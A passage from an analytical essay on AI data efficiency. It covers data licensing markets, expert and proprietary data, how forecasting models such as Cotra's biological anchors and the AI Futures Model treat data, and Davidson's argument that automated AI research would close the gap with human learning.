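If those conditions hold, the current leaders are well placed. In an August 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are getting about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 (Patel, 2026). Compute costs them roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from it. The two companies can therefore outbid most other buyers.

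### What one more example is worth

The price of data depends on its marginal value, which is how much the next batch improves a system. Tucker and colleagues write that this value falls if better efficiency works like extra data and rises if it works like a multiplier, so they leave the overall effect open.

The claim about the multiplier is true only for some curves. The marginal value of data is the slope of f(a × d), which is a × f′(a × d). The factor a raises this value, but diminishing returns make f′ smaller at a × d than at d. If performance rises with the logarithm of the data, the two effects cancel exactly. In the two-firm example, a tenfold multiplier triples the marginal value of data for the small firm and cuts it to about an eighth for the large one.

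For language models, the Chinchilla formula implies that multiplying data efficiency always lowers the marginal value of data, measured by the reduction in loss. On the three learning curves sketched in the earlier section on scaling laws for a learner with human-level data efficiency, adding a token to a collection of 100 trillion would reduce the loss between 1/200 and 1/30 as much as it does now.

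### Bulk text

That result suggests that licences for bulk text would become cheaper, but this is a conjecture, because a small reduction in loss might still be worth a lot of money. The case is stronger for a developer that wants only human-level competence. About 1,500 books of ordinary length contain 200 million tokens, so such a developer could use out-of-copyright books and pay nobody.

Prices for licensed content are high for now. Quartz (2026) reports that News Corp's licence with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Everything-PR (2026) lists a News Corp deal with Meta at up to $50 million a year, but warns that both sides have confirmed only a minority of the deals it tracks. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 public deals and quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess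 that there are 50 to 100 private deals for each public one, so the known prices may be unrepresentative.

Some of this money pays for access to current information rather than for training. Quartz describes a shift from flat annual fees to payments each time an AI system looks something up. According to Digiday, the publisher People Inc. receives a lump sum from OpenAI and per-use payments from Microsoft. Better data efficiency would do little to reduce demand for current information, because even a model that learns efficiently can't infer today's news from old text.

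Reddit's accounts show why the market for data licences is hard to assess. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's non-advertising revenue, which includes data licences, rose 35 percent to $48 million in the third quarter of 2026. That total doesn't separate data used for training from data used live. Investors had hoped for more licences, and Reddit's shares fell 21 percent in a day after it announced no new ones, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026).

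Bargaining power also affects prices. The Reuters Institute quotes a complaint that publishers are fragmented while the buyers are a handful of companies with endless resources. Some sellers are trying to make their text harder to take for free. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit plans to test requiring people to log in to see its pages, partly to stop AI companies from copying them. Companies that copied the site earlier would keep what they have, so a login requirement would probably hurt newcomers most.

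### Expert data

Better data efficiency would reduce the number of expert tasks needed for each skill but could raise the price of each task. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the business and found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. It also cites an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train a model on each task.

Suppose a skill now takes 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, and the total including compute is $3.4 million. If a more efficient learner needed only ten tasks, and compute per task stayed the same, the total would be $34,000. Data would become worth buying for many skills that are now too specialised to justify the expense. Total spending would rise if developers bought data for more than 100 times as many skills, but we can't tell from the model whether they would.

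If a model has to learn a whole skill from ten tasks, each task needs to be very good. Developers might then compete harder for the best specialists and have less use for average ones. Tucker and colleagues similarly expect that paying doctors or lawyers to label data could become worthwhile if the marginal value of data rises. Top specialists are already scarce in some fields. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", meaning people who test AI systems by attacking them.

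### Proprietary records

The price of a firm's internal records would depend on how many other firms have similar ones. Suppose a system needs 3,000 patient records and no hospital has more than 300. At least ten hospitals have to agree, and each can demand a high price. If the system needs only 30 records, one hospital is enough and the developer can choose the cheapest. But if only one firm holds the information, greater data efficiency doesn't create a competitor, and the price could rise because a better learner can do more with the records. This is also conjecture, since the model doesn't include sellers.

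A small market in such records already exists. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that some closing startups have sold their internal messages for as much as hundreds of thousands of dollars. Typical prices are probably much lower, since Futurism reports that SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered just over $1 million, or about $10,000 per deal. Futurism also questions whether a failed company's records are the best way to teach an AI system to run a business.

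Companies still in business also sell their knowledge. The Information describes data-labelling startups that pay heating and air-conditioning companies $150,000 for data. One of these startups, micro1, recruited the head of a 14-employee firm in Michigan to compare AI models on the firm's invoices, credit applications and payroll.

### Why companies refuse to share, and what might change their minds

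Many companies get their advantage over competitors from internal data. Davidson explains in an essay for Forethought that if a company gives this data to an AI developer, its rivals may be able to use the resulting system. AI companies therefore win business customers today by promising never to train on those customers' data.

Davidson thinks a high enough price could overcome this. The data could be worth more across the whole economy than to the company that owns it, so an AI developer could pay more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. Some chief executives would still refuse because they want to run their own business or hope to get more by holding out.

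A footnote to the Forethought essay illustrates holding out with three sandwich companies, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp, which each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the industry makes $5, but the third company controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. The two sellers share the remaining $1, which is less than the $2 they made before. No two companies want to sell without the third, but once two have agreed, the third makes more by refusing.

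An offer that takes effect only if all three companies accept would solve this problem, because a company that refused would get $1 instead of $4. Better data efficiency could also help if any two companies' data became enough to earn nearly the full $9. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is, and real companies would also disagree about what their data is worth.

Davidson is more confident in exclusive deals, in which only the company that supplied the data can use the resulting system. The company's advantage then comes from an AI system instead of its employees. These deals need good data efficiency to work well, because a single firm rarely has enough records to teach today's models a whole job.

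Epoch AI's interviewees said that an exclusive practice task or environment costs four to five times as much as one the supplier can resell, a premium that roughly matches what the supplier might lose in other sales. A company's own records are different because the company may never have meant to sell them to anyone else.

Davidson lists several ways exclusive deals could fail. The company may not trust the developer to keep its promise, employees may resist training their replacements, and many firms are slow to adopt new technology. Davidson expects any delays from customer data laws to be modest because companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data. A company may also lack control over access to its own records. McLaughlin and Palazzolo, in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*, report that Salesforce stopped other software firms from searching or storing Slack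 messages even with the customer's permission.

Competition could break down this resistance, because a company that refuses AI may lose business to one that adopts it. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems improve AI software. This guess is a judgement about how firms would behave, not a result of the economic model.

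### Privacy, reliability and misuse

The effect on privacy depends partly on the marginal value of data. If that value rises, Tucker and colleagues expect firms to collect more data, though firms could also better afford methods that protect privacy. If it falls, firms have less reason to build new surveillance systems but may keep using the ones they have. Firms would also learn more from the data they already hold. For example, a firm might need fewer purchases to guess that a customer is pregnant, and it would have more reason to resist requests to delete the records.

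In the two-firm example, the marginal value of data rises for the small firm and falls for the large one, so small firms might do most of the new data collection. People who sell their own data have little bargaining power in either case. Quartz reports that Vana, a startup that pools personal data, told Axios its users typically receive a few dollars.

Systems that learn from small datasets may also be less reliable. A large dataset is more likely to contain rare cases, so a firm that no longer needs one may release a product without testing it on those cases. But human feedback on an AI system's behaviour is an expensive kind of data, and a system that needed less of it would be easier to supervise.

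The access effect makes misuse easier because more people can build any given system. Tucker and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, which would be much less disruptive if each one required thousands of hours of video. By 2019, one method needed as few as 32 frames. But defenders also gain access to better tools, so the net effect depends on whether attack or defence is easier in each field and on how quickly people adopt the defences. Software developers can use the same tools as attackers to find and fix flaws before release. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

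## What models of AI timelines and takeoff assume about the gap

Forecasting models estimate when AI will match human researchers and how fast it will improve afterwards. Of the best-known models, only the oldest treats data requirements as a separate quantity. Later models either combine data efficiency with all other software improvements or leave it out, so they don't show how much their forecast dates depend on whether the gap closes.

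### The lifetime anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, then projected when a developer could afford that much. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew the compute requirement, so Cotra derived several candidate estimates, called anchors, from biology.

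The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. This anchor assumes a machine can learn about as efficiently as a person.

Cotra doubted that assumption and raised the median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because existing systems needed so much data. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes of nonstop reading, and AlphaStar, an agent that plays the video game StarCraft II, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also inherit useful expectations that a machine would have to acquire. And things people build tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

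The median rose again, to 10²⁸ FLOP, when Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because some company would probably have built transformative AI by then if those amounts had been enough. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent and knew of no plausible way to improve data efficiency dramatically within a few years.

Cotra's doubts about the methods of the time have held up. Grok 4's training run used 500 times the original 10²⁴ FLOP and did not lead to change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But that is little evidence of what a different learning method could do with 10²⁴ FLOP.

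### The neural-network anchors

Cotra put most weight on three anchors that extrapolate from how much data neural networks needed in 2020. They use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses to process one second's worth of human experience, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. With an α of about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

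H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the length of each data point in seconds. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that handles customer calls might wait a few minutes. If a decision's results take a year to appear, each data point contains a year of experience. Cotra named H as the biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

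This table compares the anchors. The unadjusted lifetime anchor is one lifetime of experience by definition. For the neural-network anchors, the experience column shows the compute divided by F and by the number of seconds in 32 years, so it is only a rough guide to what their medians imply.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Experience needed, in lifetimes | Year reached at recent growth rates |
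|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustment | 10²⁴ | – | 1 | About 2020 |
| Lifetime, as Cotra used it | 10²⁸ | 5% | Not specified | 2024 |
| Short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% | 1 million | 2027 |
| Medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3 billion | 2030 |
| Long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10 trillion | 2034 |

The remaining weight goes to an anchor based on genome size, an anchor based on all the computation animal brains did during evolution, and the possibility that every anchor is too low.

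Even the short-horizon anchor requires about a million lifetimes of data, or roughly 3 quadrillion tokens at Cotra's rate of about three tokens per second of reading. That is 15 million times Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood, and ten times the effective stock of human text. Cotra's formula therefore implies that the gap widens as models grow, and so far it has, from 1,500-fold for GPT-3 to 200,000-fold for Llama 4 Scout. But Cotra weights the anchors on the assumption that developers can get whatever data and training environments they need, so the forecast doesn't account for delays from a shortage of text.

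In the long-horizon anchor, data efficiency is also a skill that the finished model may need. Cotra thought transformative AI might have to learn complex new skills over months or years, as people do. Natural selection gave people this ability, but a developer might have to train it into a model through practice tasks that each last for months. Under this assumption, a model would learn new skills efficiently only after extremely inefficient learning from scratch.

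### From orders of magnitude to years

The neural-network medians are 7 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the original lifetime anchor. How many years that gap represents depends on how fast effective compute grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain from better software. If new methods reach the same performance with a third of the compute, effective compute has tripled.

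Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which uses data from Epoch AI. Effective compute would take about 13 years to grow by 7 orders of magnitude at the slower rate, but about 7 years at the faster one. Growing by 14 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

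The last column of the table uses the faster rate, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025 and assuming that software has improved threefold a year since 2020. In this simple extrapolation, the dates implied by human-like efficiency and by the most demanding neural-network anchor are less than 15 years apart, so the choice of anchor matters less than it once did.

Cotra's combined forecast put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, with an 8 percent chance of it arriving before 2030. The main error was in the rate of software progress, which she put at 1.3-fold a year but which turned out to be about threefold. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers and had warned that she had researched this part of the model least. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

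Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors cancel out. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn raised the weight on the lifetime anchor from 5 percent to 10 percent, and to 16 percent in an aggressive version. The dates moved earlier, but Hobbhahn also assumed faster software progress, so the shift can't be attributed to human-like efficiency alone.

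### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model adds AI's own contribution to AI research. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, including research on chips and software, and that research raises effective compute further. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could automate all cognitive work, and a median of 3.6 years to get there from AI that could do 20 percent of it. Other accounts of the model give 2040 or 2043 for the date of full automation, and a rerun with Epoch AI's newer growth rates gives 2030.

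Davidson's takeoff model has no separate variable for data. Data efficiency affects it through the compute needed to train a fully capable system, which Davidson estimated using Cotra's method, and through later gains in software efficiency. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users change the training requirement and includes an alternative analysis with more aggressive values for it. Varying this requirement is the closest users can get to testing the effect of a more data-efficient learner in the model.

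If a new method matched human data efficiency and used as much compute per token as today's methods, the training requirement would fall 200,000-fold, or 5.3 orders of magnitude. That would bring the forecast forward by about 9.5 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about 5 years if it grows 10.7-fold. AI's contribution to research would speed up this growth and make the shift smaller.

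Effective compute credits a method for reducing the compute needed to reach a given performance, so it can miss large changes in the data needed. A method that learned from 1/200,000 as much text might use 200,000 times as much compute per token, leaving total compute unchanged. A forecast based on effective compute would then stay the same, although the shortage of text would be over and a few weeks of records might be enough to learn a job. Slowrun's winning entries would count as a step backwards, because they saved text by using far more compute.

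Epoch AI's GATE model, which covers AI automation and economic growth, has the same limitation. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, GATE gets its training requirement the same way as Davidson's model, and its inputs to AI research are automated work and compute. With median settings, it predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2034.

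### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, along with the forecasts behind it. These did not start from the brain. They extrapolated METR's measurements of AI time horizons, which are the lengths of the software tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long the tasks take people. (This is a different quantity from Cotra's horizon length, which describes training data.)

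With median settings, the simpler of the two timelines models predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, and in September 2028 if the doublings come at a steady rate. Human and AI labour was the only input to software progress, so data and compute for experiments were left out. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes a correction, unrelated to data, that would have moved the median back by about nine months.

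Time horizons have grown partly because developers bought expert data and built practice tasks. Longer tasks are harder to make and take longer to attempt. Extending the trend therefore assumes, without specifying which, that either developers will keep finding enough new data or models will need less of it.

The takeoff forecast instead uses two estimates for each step between levels of AI ability: how long human researchers would need without help, and how much AI would speed them up. The forecast has no separate entry for data efficiency, but anyone who thinks it is an unusually hard problem could lengthen one of the estimates of human research time.

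### The AI Futures Model

The same group replaced these forecasts in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. It predicts when AI will be able to replace a leading company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder. It then uses coding ability, compute for experiments and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) to predict how quickly AI will surpass the best human researchers.

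The documentation is unusually clear about data. It states that the model implicitly assumes "any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress". If A is the contribution of better algorithms to software efficiency and Q is the contribution of better data, this amounts to:

Q = A^k, with k constant

Anything that speeds up algorithmic research therefore speeds up data progress by the same proportion. This assumption seems reasonable for filtering web pages, which AI systems can do quickly, but is much less reasonable for hospital records or for business decisions whose results take a year to appear.

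Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts for this using his own judgement. He moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of data bottlenecks and possible mistakes in the model. He guesses that modelling data properly would make the forecast only "a bit" later, mostly in cases where developers can't rely fully on AI-generated data.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, considers data efficiency and continual learning the two most plausible limitations of current AI. In December 2025, he thought that progress so far might cover only a small fraction of the distance to human level, but that human-level performance could also be just a few years away. He doubted that either was necessary for automating AI research. Learning from a fleet of deployed agents might make up for poor data efficiency, and large stores of files and frequent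 retraining might make up for the lack of continual learning.

The forecast is far more sensitive to the assumption about whether doublings of the time horizon get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter for this could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other settings, switching to a steady trend adds five years. Both shifts are much larger than any adjustment the forecasters made for data.

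AI Futures Project revised its model twice in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster. The latest, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adds two ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers work twice as fast with AI, that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19.

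The assumption about data stayed the same, and Lifland repeated his earlier adjustment. But the revision added the time needed to train a new model before researchers benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A data-efficient learner that also needed less total compute could shorten this delay.

| Model | How data efficiency enters | Value chosen | Median forecast |
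|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020), lifetime anchor | Training takes about as much compute as growing up | 10²⁴ FLOP, raised to 10²⁸ | Transformative AI about 2050, all anchors combined |
| Cotra (2020), neural-network anchors | Data needs grow with parameters and horizon length | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP | As above |
| Davidson (2023) | Part of the training requirement and software efficiency | No separate value | Full automation of cognitive work 2045 |
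| GATE | Part of the training requirement and software efficiency | No separate value | AGI 2034 |
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Not included | None | Superhuman coder 2027 to 2028 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Data progress proportional to algorithmic progress | A constant ratio | Automated coder late 2030, with Lifland's settings |
| AI Futures Model (latest revision, 2026) | Unchanged | A constant ratio | About a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, with one forecaster's settings |

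### When better data counts as better algorithms

Forecasters usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any progress that more compute can't explain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes higher-quality data under that name, along with better algorithms and training techniques. Grouping them works well enough for measuring past progress, but it can mislead forecasters if data and algorithms don't keep improving at the same rate.

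Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data separately, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from data. Millidge based this on experience rather than detailed evidence. Patel and Han have since provided some evidence from experiments on small models, in which they attributed about two thirds of the gains to better text.

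Their split shows how large the error could be. Suppose software efficiency improves threefold a year, with about a third of that, on a logarithmic scale, coming from recipes and the rest from data. If data stopped improving, the rate would fall to about 1.5-fold a year. With compute still growing 3.6-fold, effective compute would grow about 5.3-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. If a forecast required five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, reaching them would take about seven years instead of five.

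The error matters more for takeoff, because a software intelligence explosion relies on better software while the stock of chips grows slowly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI systems do the research, progress keeps speeding up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

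If two thirds of past software progress came from better data and that source ran out, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.4, and progress would most likely slow down instead of accelerating. This is a worst case, because it assumes that automated researchers could not improve data. Much of the past improvement in data came from research on filtering and selecting text, which AI systems could continue. Results from small models may also overstate the role of data. Davidson argued in 2026 that data shortages would not prevent an explosion.

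If researchers closed the gap, data would stop holding back progress in many fields, and a model based on past trends would predict the effects too late. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates AI research. If closing the gap saved compute and data equally, the 200,000-fold gain would supply 5.3 of those orders of magnitude.

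AI can become more efficient in compute without becoming more efficient in data. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses an estimate of AI's ultimate limits, based on Chinchilla scaling, in which the ideal system has a brain the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years. This system would save compute because its network is tiny, but it would need about 30,000 lifetimes of experience. Forethought's James Tillman doubts the estimate.

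### Trends and breakthroughs

All these models mostly extend smooth trends, but a new learning method could close much of the gap at once. Cotra did distinguish steady progress from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible training run feasible. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new approach would probably make Cotra's calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by 2026, and progress came from the existing approach faster than Cotra expected.

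Kokotajlo has raised the possibility of modeling some chance each year that a new approach changes the trend. For data efficiency, this may be more realistic than assuming steady improvement. If a method that closed the gap had a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, for example, it would have about a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years. But nobody has good evidence for choosing 5 percent rather than 1 or 20.

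### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel summarizes two forecasts of whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than a 50 percent chance, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives it about 20 percent. In the conversation, Erdil himself said 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. His median for full automation is 2040. Patel had just moved to expecting superintelligence by 2030, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

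Erdil says the main disagreement is about what he calls the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the amounts of compute and data, excluding machine-written data, stay roughly fixed. AI systems find ways to use both more efficiently, which produces better systems, and this continues for many orders of magnitude. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that this will happen.

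Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects limitations such as poor data efficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once that happens, leaving systems that learn flexibly from all kinds of experience.

Data efficiency therefore explains only part of their difference, and neither forecast includes a number for it. Kokotajlo expects automated research to close the gap, so today's gap gives him little reason to expect a delay. To change his forecast, a critic would have to show that AI can't automate research while it still learns so inefficiently, or that automated researchers couldn't fix the problem. Erdil thinks an explosion would require getting much more out of fixed amounts of both data and compute. Someone could agree with him about the explosion and still expect human researchers to close the gap by 2040.

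One of Erdil's predictions could provide some evidence sooner. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. If a system did this after a few hours with each unfamiliar game, the gap would have narrowed a great deal. If it needed years of practice at each one, its success would mainly show that developers could afford the practice.

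## Whether automated AI research would close the gap

Kokotajlo expects AI systems to fix their own poor data efficiency once they take over AI research. Tom Davidson argues for this in detail in a September 2026 essay for Forethought. He concludes that data shortages would slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion, and that by the end of the explosion AI would learn real-world tasks from as little data as people do.

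### Matching researchers while still data-hungry

Davidson expects three overlapping phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up current methods until AI matches human researchers. In the second, AI improves AI software very quickly inside a data centre, while the stock of chips hardly grows. In the third, AI learns thousands of other jobs from data about each one.

The first phase ends when a company's AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. Davidson guesses that the AIs and researchers together might then supply ten times as much research labour as the researchers alone. If labour accounts for half of software progress and compute for the rest, software would improve about √10, or roughly three, times as fast.

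AI could match human researchers overall even if it needed far more data than they do to learn something new, because it would be faster, more numerous and better read. One objection is that some parts of AI research have very little data, so AI would need human-level data efficiency before it could match researchers at all. Davidson replies that people would keep doing those parts. If AI worked alone, it would do them clumsily, with constant testing and a lot of thinking, and make up the time on other parts.

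A more difficult problem, raised by a reader in a comment on the Forethought essay, is that good research taste has to keep up with a changing field. Progress may therefore not accelerate until AI can acquire taste about as efficiently as people do. If so, the explosion can't close the gap, because human researchers would have to close most of it first.

Davidson concedes that data could significantly delay the first phase, because RL still generalises only to a limited degree and companies may have to build practice data for most parts of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) says that phase is not over, citing early evidence from a new Epoch AI test that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

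### Millions of examples of every job

In Davidson's scenario, automated researchers find a data-efficient algorithm before companies try to automate most other work. AI would then need no more examples of a job than a person does, and a few months of recordings could supply them. This is a response to sceptics, who often say that automating the economy would require millions of examples of every job, which would take decades to collect. Davidson agrees that today's algorithms would need something like that.

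He lists four ways to get such an algorithm: better training from scratch, better in-context learning, machine-written data based on real data, and an entirely new approach. He isn't sure that training from scratch will reach human level, because nobody knows how much its data efficiency has improved so far. He expects some combination to work.

Davidson counts only real-world data when he measures data efficiency. A system that wrote itself a million practice examples for every real one would still qualify as data-efficient, though it might need a lot of compute. This definition makes the goal easier to reach than matching how people learn, and it is the right measure for collecting data about jobs.

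### Quantity and quality during the explosion

Training sets have grown enormously and can't keep growing at that rate. Davidson thinks this matters little for a software intelligence explosion, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Running more experiments doesn't require more data, since researchers can reuse the same dataset. With compute almost fixed, AI systems couldn't train on a thousand times as much data even if they had it.

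This addresses the quantity of data, but much of past software progress seems to have come from better data, which may become harder to find. Until now, developers have mostly collected or copied skilled people's work. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI does this work better than the best bankers, nobody can supply examples better than what the AI already produces.

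AI would then have to create its own training data, which would take more effort than hiring bankers to write tasks. It could think about a problem for much longer than usual and train on the result, or set itself programming tasks harder than building any existing software. Davidson expects this to work because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Experts already write tasks that they couldn't solve but whose answers they can check.

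The effect may be small. Training data in many fields has been approaching the level of the best people for some time, and Davidson thinks it plausible that progress in those fields hasn't slowed. But answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. A program can test code in seconds, while a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. AI research falls in between, since a training run gives a clear result but can be expensive.

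### Techniques that nobody has written about

Current models learned how the transformer, the network design behind most language models, works from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs written by people. If AI invents a replacement, it will have no such material to learn from. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on those it invents. Davidson calls the extra work needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

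A data-inefficient model learns little from a single paper in its training data, so an AI that invented something would have to write a large and varied set of examples to teach the next model about it. Models also often learn less from machine-written text than from human text. Of Davidson's bottlenecks, this one is most directly about the gap, because poor data efficiency would hold back the research meant to fix it.

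Davidson expects companies to get past data limits by improving data efficiency, using machine-written examples or relying on in-context learning. He also thinks AI will eventually learn new techniques much better than people do. Thousands of copies of an AI could practise a month-old method at the same time, accumulating years of experience that no person could yet have.

### Equal delays and growing ones

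Davidson's claim that progress would still accelerate despite these problems depends on them slowing every step by about the same proportion. In an example from a footnote in the Forethought essay, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes both steps take 50 percent longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

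The conclusion in that example holds even if the delays are very unequal. Progress would keep accelerating unless the second step took more than six months, six times its original length.

Progress would be much easier to stop if it accelerated less to begin with. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is only 1.2, and progress stops accelerating if r falls to 1. In a simple version of their model with r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency is about 1.12 times as fast as the previous one (2^(1 − 1/r)). The table shows the effect of equal and growing delays if the first doubling would otherwise take three months.

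| Delay | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 50% every time | 4.5 months | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 50%, then 75%, 100% and 125% | 4.5 months | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If delays keep growing, progress no longer accelerates. Davidson argues that losing human examples makes every later step harder by about the same amount. That is reasonable once the human examples are useless, but they would probably lose their value gradually. The first new technique might resemble the transformer enough for old tutorials to help, but the fifth might not. Delays would grow during that period, which could temporarily interrupt the acceleration if r is close to 1.

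Delays could also shrink. Davidson writes that the paradigm tax would disappear once AI could master a new technique without human writing about it. He also describes a model in which better data gets gradually harder to produce as it approaches the best human level. Past trends would then already reflect this growing difficulty, and progress beyond that level would be faster than forecasters expect. He prefers the version with a single slowdown because copying existing expertise seems to him quite different from creating something better.

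Overall, Davidson would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is his judgement and isn't derived from a model. A doubling would turn a one-year explosion into a two-year one, which would matter a great deal to anyone preparing for it.

### Whether learning algorithms transfer

The last step of the argument is that an algorithm developed on computer tasks would also learn to do other work. Trained networks do poorly at tasks they weren't trained on. A network trained on chess can't play Go, and a language model can't label images unless it was also trained on images.

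Davidson says this confuses the trained network with the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. People trained in physics can't practise medicine, but they could have learned medicine with the same brain. The human learning algorithm evolved in people who hunted on the savannah, yet it can learn string theory.

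In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) adds the example of reasoning models, which researchers first developed on school mathematics and simple programming problems and which now help in many other fields.

These algorithms work in many fields, but most don't show that data efficiency transfers. The transformer can control a robot, but only after far more practice than a person needs. After two hours of practice at each Atari game, EfficientZero V2 far outscored people at Asterix but scored zero in Freeway. An algorithm's built-in assumptions can help it learn one task quickly and slow it down on others.

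The human brain is the best evidence, because people learn efficiently in fields that did not exist while the brain was evolving. But people designed writing, textbooks and software to suit human learners. AI systems could use the same materials but would not necessarily learn from them as easily.

Davidson suggests that AI researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns very different ones. His examples include World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and outdated government computer systems. Researchers could also add a few real-world tasks and keep improving the algorithm until it learned all of them efficiently, whereas evolution could not test the brain on tasks such as accounting.

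This is a sensible plan, and it lets people test the premise before relying on it. It would still provide weaker evidence about physical work, or about tasks whose feedback takes months, than about computer use.

### Tom Reed and the missing data

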